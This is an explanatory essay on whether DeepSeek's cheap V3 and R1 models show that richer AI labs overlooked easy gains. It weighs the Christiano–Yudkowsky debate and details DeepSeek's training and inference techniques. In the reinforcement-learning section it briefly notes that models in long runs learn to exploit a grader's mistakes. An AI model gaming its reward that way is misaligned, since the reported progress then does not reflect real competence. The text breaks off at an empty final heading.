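# Do efficiency gains at resource-constrained AI labs show that richer labs missed easy improvements?

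## What would show that rich AI labs overlook easy gains?

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded that trades using computer models. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 came close to the best American model of its kind on tests of mathematics and programming. It builds on V3, a general-purpose model from December 2024 for which DeepSeek had reported a training cost of under $6 million. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download their trained parameters. DeepSeek did this work under US export controls, which since October 2022 have limited the AI chips that firms may sell to China. A week after R1 appeared, the share prices of American chip companies fell sharply, and the public took up a question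 that specialists had been asking, whether the richest AI labs had missed easy improvements.

### Compute, training and scaling

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts text well. Engineers measure this work in compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the chips perform. The first and usually largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Later stages turn the result into an assistant or teach it to reason at length. A training run is one complete pass that produces a model. Labs do many smaller experiments before committing to a run, and the price of the run does not include those experiments. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and it costs money for as long as people use the model.

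More training compute gives a better model, with regular but diminishing returns. Across many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the avoidable part of the model's prediction error by about the same percentage. This regularity, which the field calls scaling, is a large part of why the leading labs spend so heavily on chips.

Scaling also lets us measure a better method by how much compute it saves. If a new design reaches the same result with half the compute, it has a compute multiplier of 2. A lab that adopts it can halve its compute bill, or spend the same amount and train a model that would have needed twice the compute under the old design. When improvements do not overlap, their multipliers compound, so three gains of 1.3 each give about 2.2. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability as better methods and data accumulate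 across the field.

A compute-poor lab, with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute, can therefore match a leader's model in two ways. It can use efficiency gains that the leader lacks, or it can build its model later, once everyone's methods have improved. Much of the dispute over DeepSeek is about how much each contributed.

### The competition argument

The case for expecting rich labs to have missed little predates DeepSeek. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made it in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay on the broader question of whether very powerful AI would arrive as a breakthrough within a small group or through continuous acceleration. He expected continuous acceleration, because someone will usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before anyone builds the impressive one. His economic argument is that if a group can raise a given sum to train a world-changing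 system, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train a lesser system that would still have been enormously profitable.

Christiano defended this view in a September 2021 exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Yudkowsky imagines a system that starts to work only after somebody tells its builders about a single trick, such as batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network so that it trains stably. Christiano answers that he expects this to happen all the time to individual projects, but not to those with the best results, because they have already "picked the low hanging fruit". The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point: if a trivial change would make an AI company's product ten times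 better, the company will make it. A firm could go overnight from selling almost nothing to selling millions of units by setting up a sales department, but only if its chief executive had been indifferent to profit for years.

Christiano attached conditions to the argument that affect how well it applies to DeepSeek. In Christiano and Yudkowsky, the record of a conversation that November, he says that giant jumps are typically surprising where many people work on a problem and make steady progress, and that many people will generally work on a problem that is worth a lot of money. His prediction is therefore stronger for more crowded fields. He did not think language modelling was very competitive in 2021, and estimated that it was three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the semiconductor industry. Investment had grown enormously by the end of 2024, so DeepSeek's models are a fairer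 test of the argument than anything available when he made it.

He also allowed for large ordinary gains. He called a twofold cut in training time "par for the course" when some people at Google had thought about architectures for a while, and he did not expect such gains to shrink much over the next few years. He said in Yudkowsky and Christiano that a competitor whose methods improve faster than the incumbents' can produce a very large win, but he was betting that such a competitor would usually be noticed while it was still slightly worse than its predecessor. R1, which was a little behind the best American model, looks at first like such a competitor.

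### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky objects that competition can only remove the gains that competitors know about. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's term "secrets" for things that are knowable but not yet widely known. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he argues that on Christiano's picture, nobody could spend $1 billion of compute on the decisive line of research before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, because its value would already be common knowledge. He thinks few industries have worked like that. When DeepMind, Google's AI lab, built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, companies were investing billions in better software, but no other medium-sized team backed by a corporation's chips was trying to build such a system. Investment in the wider field was large but not "dense enough to guarantee overlap" on that particular problem.

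Yudkowsky also argued from financial markets, where many traders compete and the barriers to entry are low. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, another session of the 2021 discussions, he noted that prices were swinging over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, several weeks after he had read about them. If markets can react that late, he saw little reason to expect AI researchers to recognise the value of an idea promptly. Christiano replied that the market had fallen 1.5 per cent in a few days, after drifting down 2.5 per cent over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky granted that a move of that size was close to noise and said he had meant the wider swings nearer to Evergrande itself. The example is therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that AI labs overlook easy gains.

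A better example comes from statistics. Physicists invented Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method of calculating with complicated probabilities by random sampling, in the early 1950s. Bayesian statisticians, who badly needed such a method, started using it only around 1990, although the original version could have solved many of their problems. This shows that a research community can leave a published tool unused for decades. It is harder to say whether one can do so with billions of dollars at stake.

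Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, raised a different difficulty in another session, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He said that whether a far more efficient algorithm is within reach is just a fact about the physical world. If he is right, a long run of small improvements is limited evidence about what remains to be found.

Yudkowsky did not forecast anything like what the popular reading of DeepSeek describes. In Christiano and Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked him whether he believed that some people with $1 million to $10 million a year might far surpass several labs with budgets above $1 billion. He answered that this was still very possible in principle but probably not his leading expectation, because so many of the interesting recent results had come from people spending huge amounts of compute.

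### Four explanations of an efficiency gain

When a compute-poor lab does something with less compute than the leaders appeared to need, there are four possible explanations.

1. The gain was new to everyone. No other lab had it, and finding it took effort or luck that rivals could not have bought cheaply.
2. Rivals knew it and kept it private. The newcomer rediscovered the gain, or made it public first.
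3. Rivals knew it, but it was not worth adopting in their circumstances.
4. Rivals overlooked it. They could have found the improvement and used it at a profit, and they did not.

A smaller lab's efficiency gain counts directly against the view that competition makes research efficient only if richer labs overlooked it. The gain could be a new discovery, which a competitive field still produces because labs spend research money to make discoveries. Richer labs could already be using the method privately, in which case the gap is in public knowledge and the leaders may be further ahead than they look. They could also have declined the technique because it was unprofitable, which is a sound decision. More than one explanation can apply to the same model, since its efficiency usually comes from several techniques that may have different explanations.

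An efficiency gain counts as overlooked, rather than new to everyone, if a rich lab didn't use it even though the idea was already published or a few weeks of cheap experiments would have revealed it. Defenders of the labs can always suppose that the labs already knew about a gain and kept it secret, so that explanation needs evidence from before the newcomer's release.

A rich lab normally has more reason than a poor one to adopt an efficient method, because engineering costs are largely fixed while savings grow with the size of the training run. Suppose a method halves the compute for a run and costs $5 million in engineers' time. A lab with a $6 million run would save $3 million, less than the method costs, while a lab with a $100 million run would save $50 million. Anyone who argues that the method was not worth adopting at a rich lab therefore needs a specific reason, such as that it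 suits only certain chips, or that it would have delayed a release and lost the lab more than it saved.

### A precedent from 2021

The participants in the 2021 discussions had a real example in EfficientZero, a program published by an academic team that learns Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. It builds on DeepMind's MuZero, which had trained on 200 million frames. In Christiano and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky at first said the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view outright, because academics had apparently overtaken a rich lab on a project where the lab had made a substantial effort.

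EfficientZero's method at first strengthened the impression that DeepMind had simply overlooked an easy gain. MuZero learns an internal model of the game from a few numbers, such as the reward. EfficientZero also compares the state it predicted with the state that actually followed, which provides hundreds of numbers of feedback at each step. Beth Barnes, another participant, called this a super obvious thing to do, recalled people discussing it around 2018, and wondered why DeepMind had not already tried it.

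Later evidence undercut this example. A friend at DeepMind told Barnes that the lab had tried the technique before it was focusing on data efficiency, found that it didn't help in that setting, and apparently ignored it for a while afterwards. DeepMind also published similar results almost immediately. Barnes's account is second-hand and rests on one unnamed person, but together with the quick publication it suggests that the lab knew the technique and had little use for it. DeepMind may still have overlooked a gain during the time it ignored the technique, since a lab that shelves an idea after one failure can be slow to try it again when its aims change.

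The gain was also smaller than it first appeared. The number of frames suggested an improvement of up to 2,000 times, but Gwern, a pseudonymous independent researcher, estimated that the more data-efficient version of MuZero would have needed only about four times as much data to do as well. Christiano suspected that the true figure was somewhat higher, but he guessed that the two preceding years had brought fourfold and twofold gains, which made another fourfold gain unremarkable. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was standard for software, and later conceded the point to Christiano.

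Christiano had also said that if DeepMind had put at least as much work into the same goal after MuZero and made no significant progress, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a big advance. A big advance in those circumstances would have troubled him. A gain that rich labs searched for and missed is therefore stronger evidence that they overlook easy improvements than a gain they never sought.

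### What each side predicts

Christiano and Yudkowsky stated some of the following predictions themselves, and the others follow from their arguments.

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Size of gains relative to trend | Close to the field's usual rate; large jumps are rare, and rarer as spending grows | Close to the usual rate most of the time, with an occasional gain far above it |
| Prior publication | Rich labs soon adopt a published idea that would pay them | Valuable ideas can sit in print, unused or uncombined, for years |
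| Cost of discovery | Large gains usually take large research budgets | A small team in a thinly explored spot can find something worth far more than it spent |
| Speed of matching | Fast, because rivals already work on similar methods | Fast once a public success has shown what the idea is worth |

Selection can make the row on cost misleading. Christiano said in Yudkowsky and Christiano that it surprises him when research yields something worth much more than it cost, but even a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case that somebody had picked because it worked well. DeepSeek is such a case, since it drew attention because it succeeded. A fair estimate of what labs can find on small budgets would include the compute-poor labs that found nothing of note.

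A reader commenting on the transcript of Christiano and Yudkowsky pointed out that the opposing prediction, of smooth progress, also has a weakness, because it depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. Powered flight was an uncrowded problem when the Wright brothers took it up, although flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. Similarly, getting the most out of export-limited chips was not a crowded problem in 2024, although training large language models was one of the most crowded in the world. Anyone who chooses the narrow description after the event can explain away every surprise. Christiano replied that such surprises account for a very small share of technological progress however one measures it, but this claim about averages does not settle where to draw the boundary in a given case. The broad description seems right for DeepSeek, because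 every lab with a language model stood to gain financially from a cheaper way to train or run it.

The two columns agree in the row on matching, which limits what the speed of imitation can show. Suppose every leading lab has a newcomer's technique within six months. On Christiano's account, they were already close to it, while on Yudkowsky's, they were nowhere near it until the newcomer published, and then they rushed to copy it. Yudkowsky describes this pattern in Yudkowsky and Christiano as a road whose first steps were secrets and which now has "dozens of competing chasers". Fast spread shows that a technique is easy to copy once people know it works. Finding out whether rivals had it earlier requires evidence from before the release, such as a paper or an internal project, or a matching model that appeared sooner than anyone could have built it from scratch.

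### The need for a measure of normal progress

The row on size offers the most promising test, but using it requires a figure for the usual rate of progress. Suppose a newcomer matches an 18-month-old model with one-eighth of the compute. If the compute needed for a fixed capability normally halves every year, it would have fallen by a factor of about 2.8 in that time. An eightfold cut would normally take three years, so the newcomer is a year and a half ahead of the usual rate. If the requirement normally falls fourfold a year, 18 months of ordinary progress gives exactly a factor of eight, and the newcomer's gain is not unusual.

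Christiano himself proposed this kind of measure, which tracks how fast the compute required for a given task falls. Yudkowsky thought it would be "a cool thing to measure", though not obviously relevant to anything important. In Christiano and colleagues, Christiano cited OpenAI's study of image recognition, where the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard had halved in a little over a year. He expected most other tasks to improve more slowly than twofold a year. Neither the figure nor his guess necessarily applies to the language models of 2024.

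The choice of metric also matters. Go programs gained about one stone (a unit of playing strength) a year from 1980 to 2015, and in the same conversation Christiano used this trend to judge AlphaGo and its successors. He first estimated that the strongest of them was five or six years ahead of the trend. Within a few hours, after recalculating in Elo, the rating system that chess also uses, his best guess was about ten years. Yudkowsky worried that people could search the past for whichever metric made events look predictable again. Christiano could answer that his Go graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, but that reply works only because someone had plotted the trend in advance.

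Even with a sound measurement of one case, the strength of the evidence depends on the result. Yudkowsky pointed out in Christiano and Yudkowsky that progress which sometimes jumps must still look slow nearly all the time. In such a world, Christiano would win a little credit most weeks, and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two. A DeepSeek result on the trend would therefore mildly support Christiano, though Yudkowsky also expects to see such results often. It would be much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky if DeepSeek were far above the trend and got there with techniques that rich labs could have used but did not.

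## How did DeepSeek train a strong model with so little computing power?

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in a little under two months, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, so it complied with the export rules at the time. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours.

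Engineers usually estimate training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Each parameter needs about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training works out how to correct it. A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N counts only the active ones. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, follows the same convention for a range of open-weight models. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, so its pretraining took

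6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

After R1's release, many people suspected DeepSeek of understating its chip use. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, then made the same calculation and concluded that the reported chip-hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

A lab can shorten a training run by getting a better model from each operation or by doing more operations per chip-hour, and DeepSeek did both. Its mixture of experts, load balancing and multi-token prediction are meant to produce a better model for a given amount of arithmetic. Its 8-bit numbers and communication scheduling let the chips do the arithmetic faster, which saves chip-hours without lowering the FLOP estimate.

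### Many small experts

V3 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token use information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and usually holds most of the parameters. In a dense model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

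In V3, 58 of the 61 layers each have 256 routed experts and one shared expert. The router scores each routed expert between 0 and 1 by comparing the token's internal representation with a learned vector for that expert. The eight routed experts with the highest scores process the token, and the shared expert processes every token. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighting the eight routed ones by their scores. By Epoch AI's count, the routed experts hold about 653 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters, and each token uses one thirty-second of those 653 billion.

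Earlier mixture-of-experts models typically had 8 or 16 large experts and sent each token to one or two. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) at DeepSeek argued that a large expert has to learn too many unrelated things. They split each expert into smaller ones and activated proportionally more of them, which keeps the amount of arithmetic the same but allows far more combinations. For example, there are 120 ways to choose 2 experts from 16, but about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 from 64. The shared expert is meant to learn what is useful for every token, so that the others don't each have to learn it. When the researchers switched it off in a small model and activated one more routed expert instead, the prediction error rose from 1.808 to 2.414.

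This is the technique with the best evidence of a large saving. Dai and colleagues ran comparisons at three sizes:

- With 2 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the new design predicted text as well as an older mixture of experts (Google's GShard design) that used about 1.35 times the compute.
- With 16 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, it roughly matched DeepSeek's own dense 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the same data, with 40 per cent of the compute.
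- With 145 billion parameters and 245 billion tokens, it roughly matched a dense 67-billion-parameter model with 28.5 per cent of the compute. A version with half as many active experts came close with 18.2 per cent.

The two larger comparisons correspond to compute multipliers of about 2.5 and 3.5, or 5.5 for the version with fewer active experts. At the largest size, a GShard model with nearly the same compute as DeepSeek's did worse than the dense model, so the finer experts seem to matter as well as the general mixture-of-experts design. Although DeepSeek's mixtures roughly matched the dense models overall, they were better at recalling facts and worse at multiple-choice exams. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the 145-billion-parameter model scored 39.4 per cent against 45.1 for the dense one. Dai and colleagues attribute the weaker exam results to the smaller attention part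 of their models. The largest test was a short preliminary run, and DeepSeek has not published a dense counterpart to V3, so the multiplier at V3's size is an extrapolation.

### Load balancing and multi-token prediction

Without correction, a router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts, which then improve faster and receive still more tokens while the others learn little. Because the experts are on different chips, the other chips also sit idle until the busiest expert finishes. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty in the training objective that grows with the imbalance. But the penalty sometimes pushes tokens away from the experts that suit them best.

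DeepSeek mostly did without the penalty. It gave each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when picking the top eight. After every training step, the system lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises that of each underloaded expert by the same amount. The bias affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their outputs get. In a small-scale test in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), the penalty left the busiest expert with 94 per cent more work than an equal share, while the bias method left it with 3 per cent more. Prediction error was almost identical under the two methods.

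DeepSeek trained V3 with multi-token prediction. At each position, the model predicts the next token and then uses a small extra module to predict the one after it, so it gets more feedback from the same text. DeepSeek can discard the module after training or use it to generate text faster.

DeepSeek tested both changes by ablation, which means training two models that differ only in the feature under study. It used models of about 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens, and models of about 229 billion parameters on 578 billion tokens for balancing and 540 billion for multi-token prediction. The larger models gave these results:

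| Test | Balancing by penalty | Balancing by bias | One-token prediction | Two-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.656 | 0.652 | 0.658 | 0.657 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (%) | 68.3 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| HumanEval, programming (%) | 40.2 | 46.3 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 70.7 | 74.5 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MATH, competition mathematics (%) | 37.2 | 39.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 |

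The programming gains of 6 and 9 percentage points amount to only about 10 and 15 problems, because HumanEval has 164. Text prediction, the steadiest measure, hardly changes. DeepSeek did not convert either result into a compute multiplier, and the extra prediction module takes some compute. Both changes probably helped V3, but neither can explain much of its low training cost.

A further experiment suggests why the bias method helps. In models with 1 billion parameters, the usual penalty for imbalance within each text gave an error of 2.258. The bias method and a penalty for imbalance only across a whole batch of texts both gave 2.253. The benefit therefore seems to come from letting the model rely on a few specialised experts for a single text, such as a computer program. Any lab that already used a penalty could have gained this benefit by measuring balance across each batch instead of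 within each text.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

Labs normally train language models with 16-bit numbers. The H800 can in theory multiply 8-bit numbers (FP8) twice as fast, and they use half the memory. But an 8-bit number can have only 256 values, and a training run adds up trillions of these numbers, so rounding errors can ruin it.

Outliers are the main danger. Software normally rescales a whole table of numbers so that its largest entry fits the format. In the version of FP8 that DeepSeek used, the largest possible value is 448 and the smallest above zero is about 0.002. Suppose most entries in a table are near 0.001 and one is 1,000. Rescaling divides everything by about 2.2, so the outlier fits but the ordinary entries round to zero. DeepSeek rescaled small groups of numbers separately, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its own group. The groups were strips of 128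 numbers for the signals passing through the network and blocks of 128 × 128 for its parameters.

DeepSeek also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers. In one test with sums of 4,096 terms, this caused errors of nearly 2 per cent. The engineers therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms. They kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits, including attention, the router and the master copy of the parameters.

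DeepSeek compared 8-bit with 16-bit training on models of about 16 billion parameters (trained on 1.33 trillion tokens) and 230 billion parameters (about 0.9 trillion tokens). The prediction error differed by less than 0.25 per cent, which is within the normal variation between runs. But when DeepSeek used 128 × 128 blocks for the correction signals as well, a 16-billion-parameter model failed to train. These tests show that the method does little harm, but they don't measure how much time it saved. The twofold speed-up is a theoretical limit that applies only to the multiplications done in 8 bits.

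### Moving data between chips

Under the export rules, the H800 could still do AI arithmetic about as fast as the H100. But Nvidia cut the speed of NVLink, which connects the eight chips inside a server, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). A slower network called InfiniBand connects the servers to each other.

DeepSeek dealt with the slower NVLink most directly by avoiding tensor parallelism during training. This common technique splits each layer's calculations across several chips, which then have to exchange partial results at every layer. Labs use it partly because a large model does not fit in one chip's memory. DeepSeek saved enough memory in other ways to do without it, for example by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

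The mixture of experts created a communication problem. DeepSeek spread each layer's routed experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens had to travel to their experts and back in each of the 58 layers. Epoch AI estimated that sending all the tokens to their experts once would move about 10²⁰ bytes and take 11 days if it all went over InfiniBand. Adding the return journeys and the correction signals could bring the total above the 55 days of the whole run. DeepSeek put the ratio of calculation to communication at about one to one, so chips that did one after the other would spend about half their time waiting.

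DualPipe, DeepSeek's scheduling method, lets chips calculate and transfer data at the same time. It builds on pipeline parallelism, in which successive groups of a model's layers sit on different chips. Batches of text pass forwards through the layers to make predictions, then backwards to calculate corrections. DualPipe pairs the forward work of one batch with the backward work of another. The chip calculates for the first batch while the second batch's data is in transit, and then the two swap. Batches enter the pipeline from both ends, so there is nearly always a pair to match. In exchange, each chip stores two copies of its share of the parameters and uses 20 of its 132 processing units for communication.

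Pipelines also waste time while later stages wait for work to arrive. The V3 report gives formulas for this idle time under a standard schedule, under ZB1P, which other researchers had already published, and under DualPipe. Suppose there are 16 stages, as in V3, and a batch takes one unit of time forwards and two backwards, with half of the backward time spent on corrections to the parameters. If overlapping doesn't shorten the calculation itself, the idle time is 45 units for the standard schedule, 15 for ZB1P and 14 for DualPipe. ZB1P would have removed most of the idle time, so DualPipe's main contribution is to hide the communication.

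DeepSeek also restricted the router so that each token goes to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses InfiniBand once for each server. NVLink, which is still about three times faster in practice, then carries it to the right chips within that server. The limit of four suits the speeds of the two networks in DeepSeek's cluster.

Of these techniques, only avoiding tensor parallelism and tuning the routes specifically address the H800's weakness. DualPipe would also help on H100s, because any lab that spreads experts over many servers has to send tokens between them, although faster NVLink would make the problem easier. The expert design, the balancing method and multi-token prediction do not depend on link speed. Eight-bit training works on any chip that supports the format, and the imprecise addition is a flaw of the whole Hopper generation, including the H100.

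DeepSeek published no comparison of training speed with and without DualPipe, but we can work out how much of the chips' capacity it used overall. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the chip-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. Epoch AI calculated that this was 23 per cent of the H800's maximum 8-bit speed, but it assumed a slower version of the H800 than DeepSeek used, so the true share is lower. Most of the chips' theoretical capacity therefore went unused. Epoch AI concluded that the puzzle about V3 is why it was so expensive, and its explanation is that mixtures of experts are hard to run efficiently.

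### The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

People often compare V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a dense open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024. Meta gives its training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). This agrees with the same formula for about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta therefore used about 11.6 times as much compute as DeepSeek. The two companies trained on similar amounts of text, so nearly all of the gap comes from the difference in active parameters. In DeepSeek's own tests of the two models straight after pretraining, V3 scored higher on most benchmarks, including MMLU (87.1 against 84.4 per cent) and MATH (61.6 against 49.0).

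The 11.6-fold difference in compute should not be credited to DeepSeek's techniques alone. In DeepSeek's experiments, the expert design gave compute multipliers of 2.5 to 5.5, which leaves a factor of roughly two to five for other causes. Training data is probably one of them, since DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and programming in its data, and V3 is well ahead of Llama on tests of those subjects. V3's largest leads are on exam questions wholly or partly in Chinese, which together with English makes up most of its training text. On plain text prediction, Llama was slightly better, at 0.542 bits per byte against 0.548.

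Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B supports this reading. It is a dense model, so it has none of the savings DeepSeek got from a mixture of experts. Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, using about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of Llama's compute. Yet in DeepSeek's tests it beat Llama on MMLU (85.0 per cent) and MATH (54.4), though it predicted plain text much worse. A lab could evidently match Llama on these benchmarks with far less compute, even without a mixture of experts. V3 did better than Qwen on most tests with about 2.4 times less compute, which is a smaller gain than the comparison with Llama suggests.

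Meta had also chosen a conventional design for Llama 3. It said that the model's architecture differed little from its predecessors' and that its gains came mainly from better data and larger scale. Comparing V3 with Llama 3 therefore does not show whether other leading labs were already training more efficiently.

FLOP estimates also leave out some of the resources V3 required. V3 needs more memory than Llama because all 671 billion parameters have to be available, even though few are active at a time. The estimate excludes the experiments that led to the final run and the compute that other labs spent on text that ended up in V3's training data. DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although it says it did not add such material on purpose.

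### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

R1 starts from the pretrained version of V3. DeepSeek taught it to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. DeepSeek used problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers and programming tasks with tests. A correct answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and there was a separate reward for putting the reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to grade the reasoning problems, because models in long training runs learn to exploit a grader's mistakes and retraining the grader takes more compute.

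The standard algorithm for this kind of training, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses a second network of about the same size as the model to estimate how well an answer is likely to turn out. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that network. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group. The advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

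Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where rᵢ is the reward for that answer.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.7, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.6. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to about 3.9, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).) GRPO therefore needs a base model that already solves some problems some of the time.

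Training then adjusts the model to increase the average, over all answers, of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD.

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the updated model would write answer i, divided by the probability under the version that wrote it. The clip function holds this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so training doesn't reward making a good answer more probable beyond the upper limit. D measures the model's drift from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek kept both restraints loose. It set β to 0.001, replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, and in R1's first stage set ε to 10, which allows an answer's probability to rise elevenfold.

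GRPO saves memory and tuning effort more than it improves results. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO keeps two copies of the model in memory while PPO keeps three, but that GRPO usually needs many more answers per question. DeepSeek compared the algorithms on a 16-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems. PPO did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings, but nearly as well after DeepSeek tuned one of them. A lab with enough chips and time to tune PPO could therefore have got similar results.

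### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek first used the method alone, without showing the model any worked examples, to train R1-Zero. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model learned from 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, or 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each question. The answers also grew much longer, because the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although it had been given no examples of doing so.

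This took little compute. Epoch AI estimated 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about a fifth of V3's pretraining, but it did not yet know the batch size and assumed 65,536 answers per step. DeepSeek reported 512 in the later version of its paper. Putting the published numbers of steps and answers into Epoch AI's formula gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, around 0.2 per cent of pretraining. The true figure may be higher, because the answers were probably longer on average than the 4,000 tokens Epoch AI assumed, but it is unlikely to be much more than 1 per cent. The share of chip time would be higher, since chips work less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time.

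Such a large gain from so little training suggests that V3 already had much of the ability. DeepSeek agrees, noting that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning, so the model could produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. Epoch AI also thought that most of the difficulty was in getting a good, cheap base model. If so, the efficiency of R1 depends largely on the efficiency of V3.

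R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. DeepSeek made R1 in four further stages, starting again from the pretrained V3:

1. It trained the model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, which people and V3 had rewritten from R1-Zero's output.
2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It collected about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, mostly from the resulting model, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and trained the pretrained V3 on all of them.
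4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

These stages improved R1's mathematics only slightly over R1-Zero, to 79.8 per cent on AIME. Its programming improved much more, as did its score on Arena-Hard, which tests the quality of a model's answers to general requests and where it rose from 53.6 to 92.3.

Before V3's release in December 2024, DeepSeek was already using an internal version of R1 to write reasoning examples for V3's final training, a case of distillation. In a test on V2.5, an earlier DeepSeek model, such examples raised the score on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems from 74.6 to 83.2 per cent and doubled the length of the answers. Some of V3's strength in mathematics therefore comes from reinforcement learning that the estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP does not include.

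## How did DeepSeek make its models cheap to run?

DeepSeek also charged little for inference. R1 launched at $2.19 per million output tokens, over 90 per cent less than OpenAI charged for o1, according to *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis. V3's mixture of experts explains part of the low running cost. Much of DeepSeek's other work on inference went into attention, the part of the model that uses earlier text, and the labs with the most users stood to gain most from making attention cheaper.

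### Why long inputs are expensive

Each attention layer has many heads, which work in parallel. Each head turns every token into a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. To process a new token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then averages their values, giving more weight to the tokens that match best. Reading an input twice as long therefore takes about four times as many comparisons.

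The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the chips store them in the key-value cache instead of recalculating them. But the model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chips have to read the whole cache from memory. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* explains that this reading takes longer than the arithmetic, leaving much of the chips' computing capacity idle.

Operators reduce the waste by serving many conversations in a batch, so that the chips read the parameters once for the whole batch. The chips still read a separate cache for each conversation, and *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for AI, notes that the total cache grows in proportion to the batch size. With a smaller cache, the chips read less data for each token. It also leaves memory for more conversations in the batch, so each reading of the parameters serves more of them.

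### Multi-head latent attention

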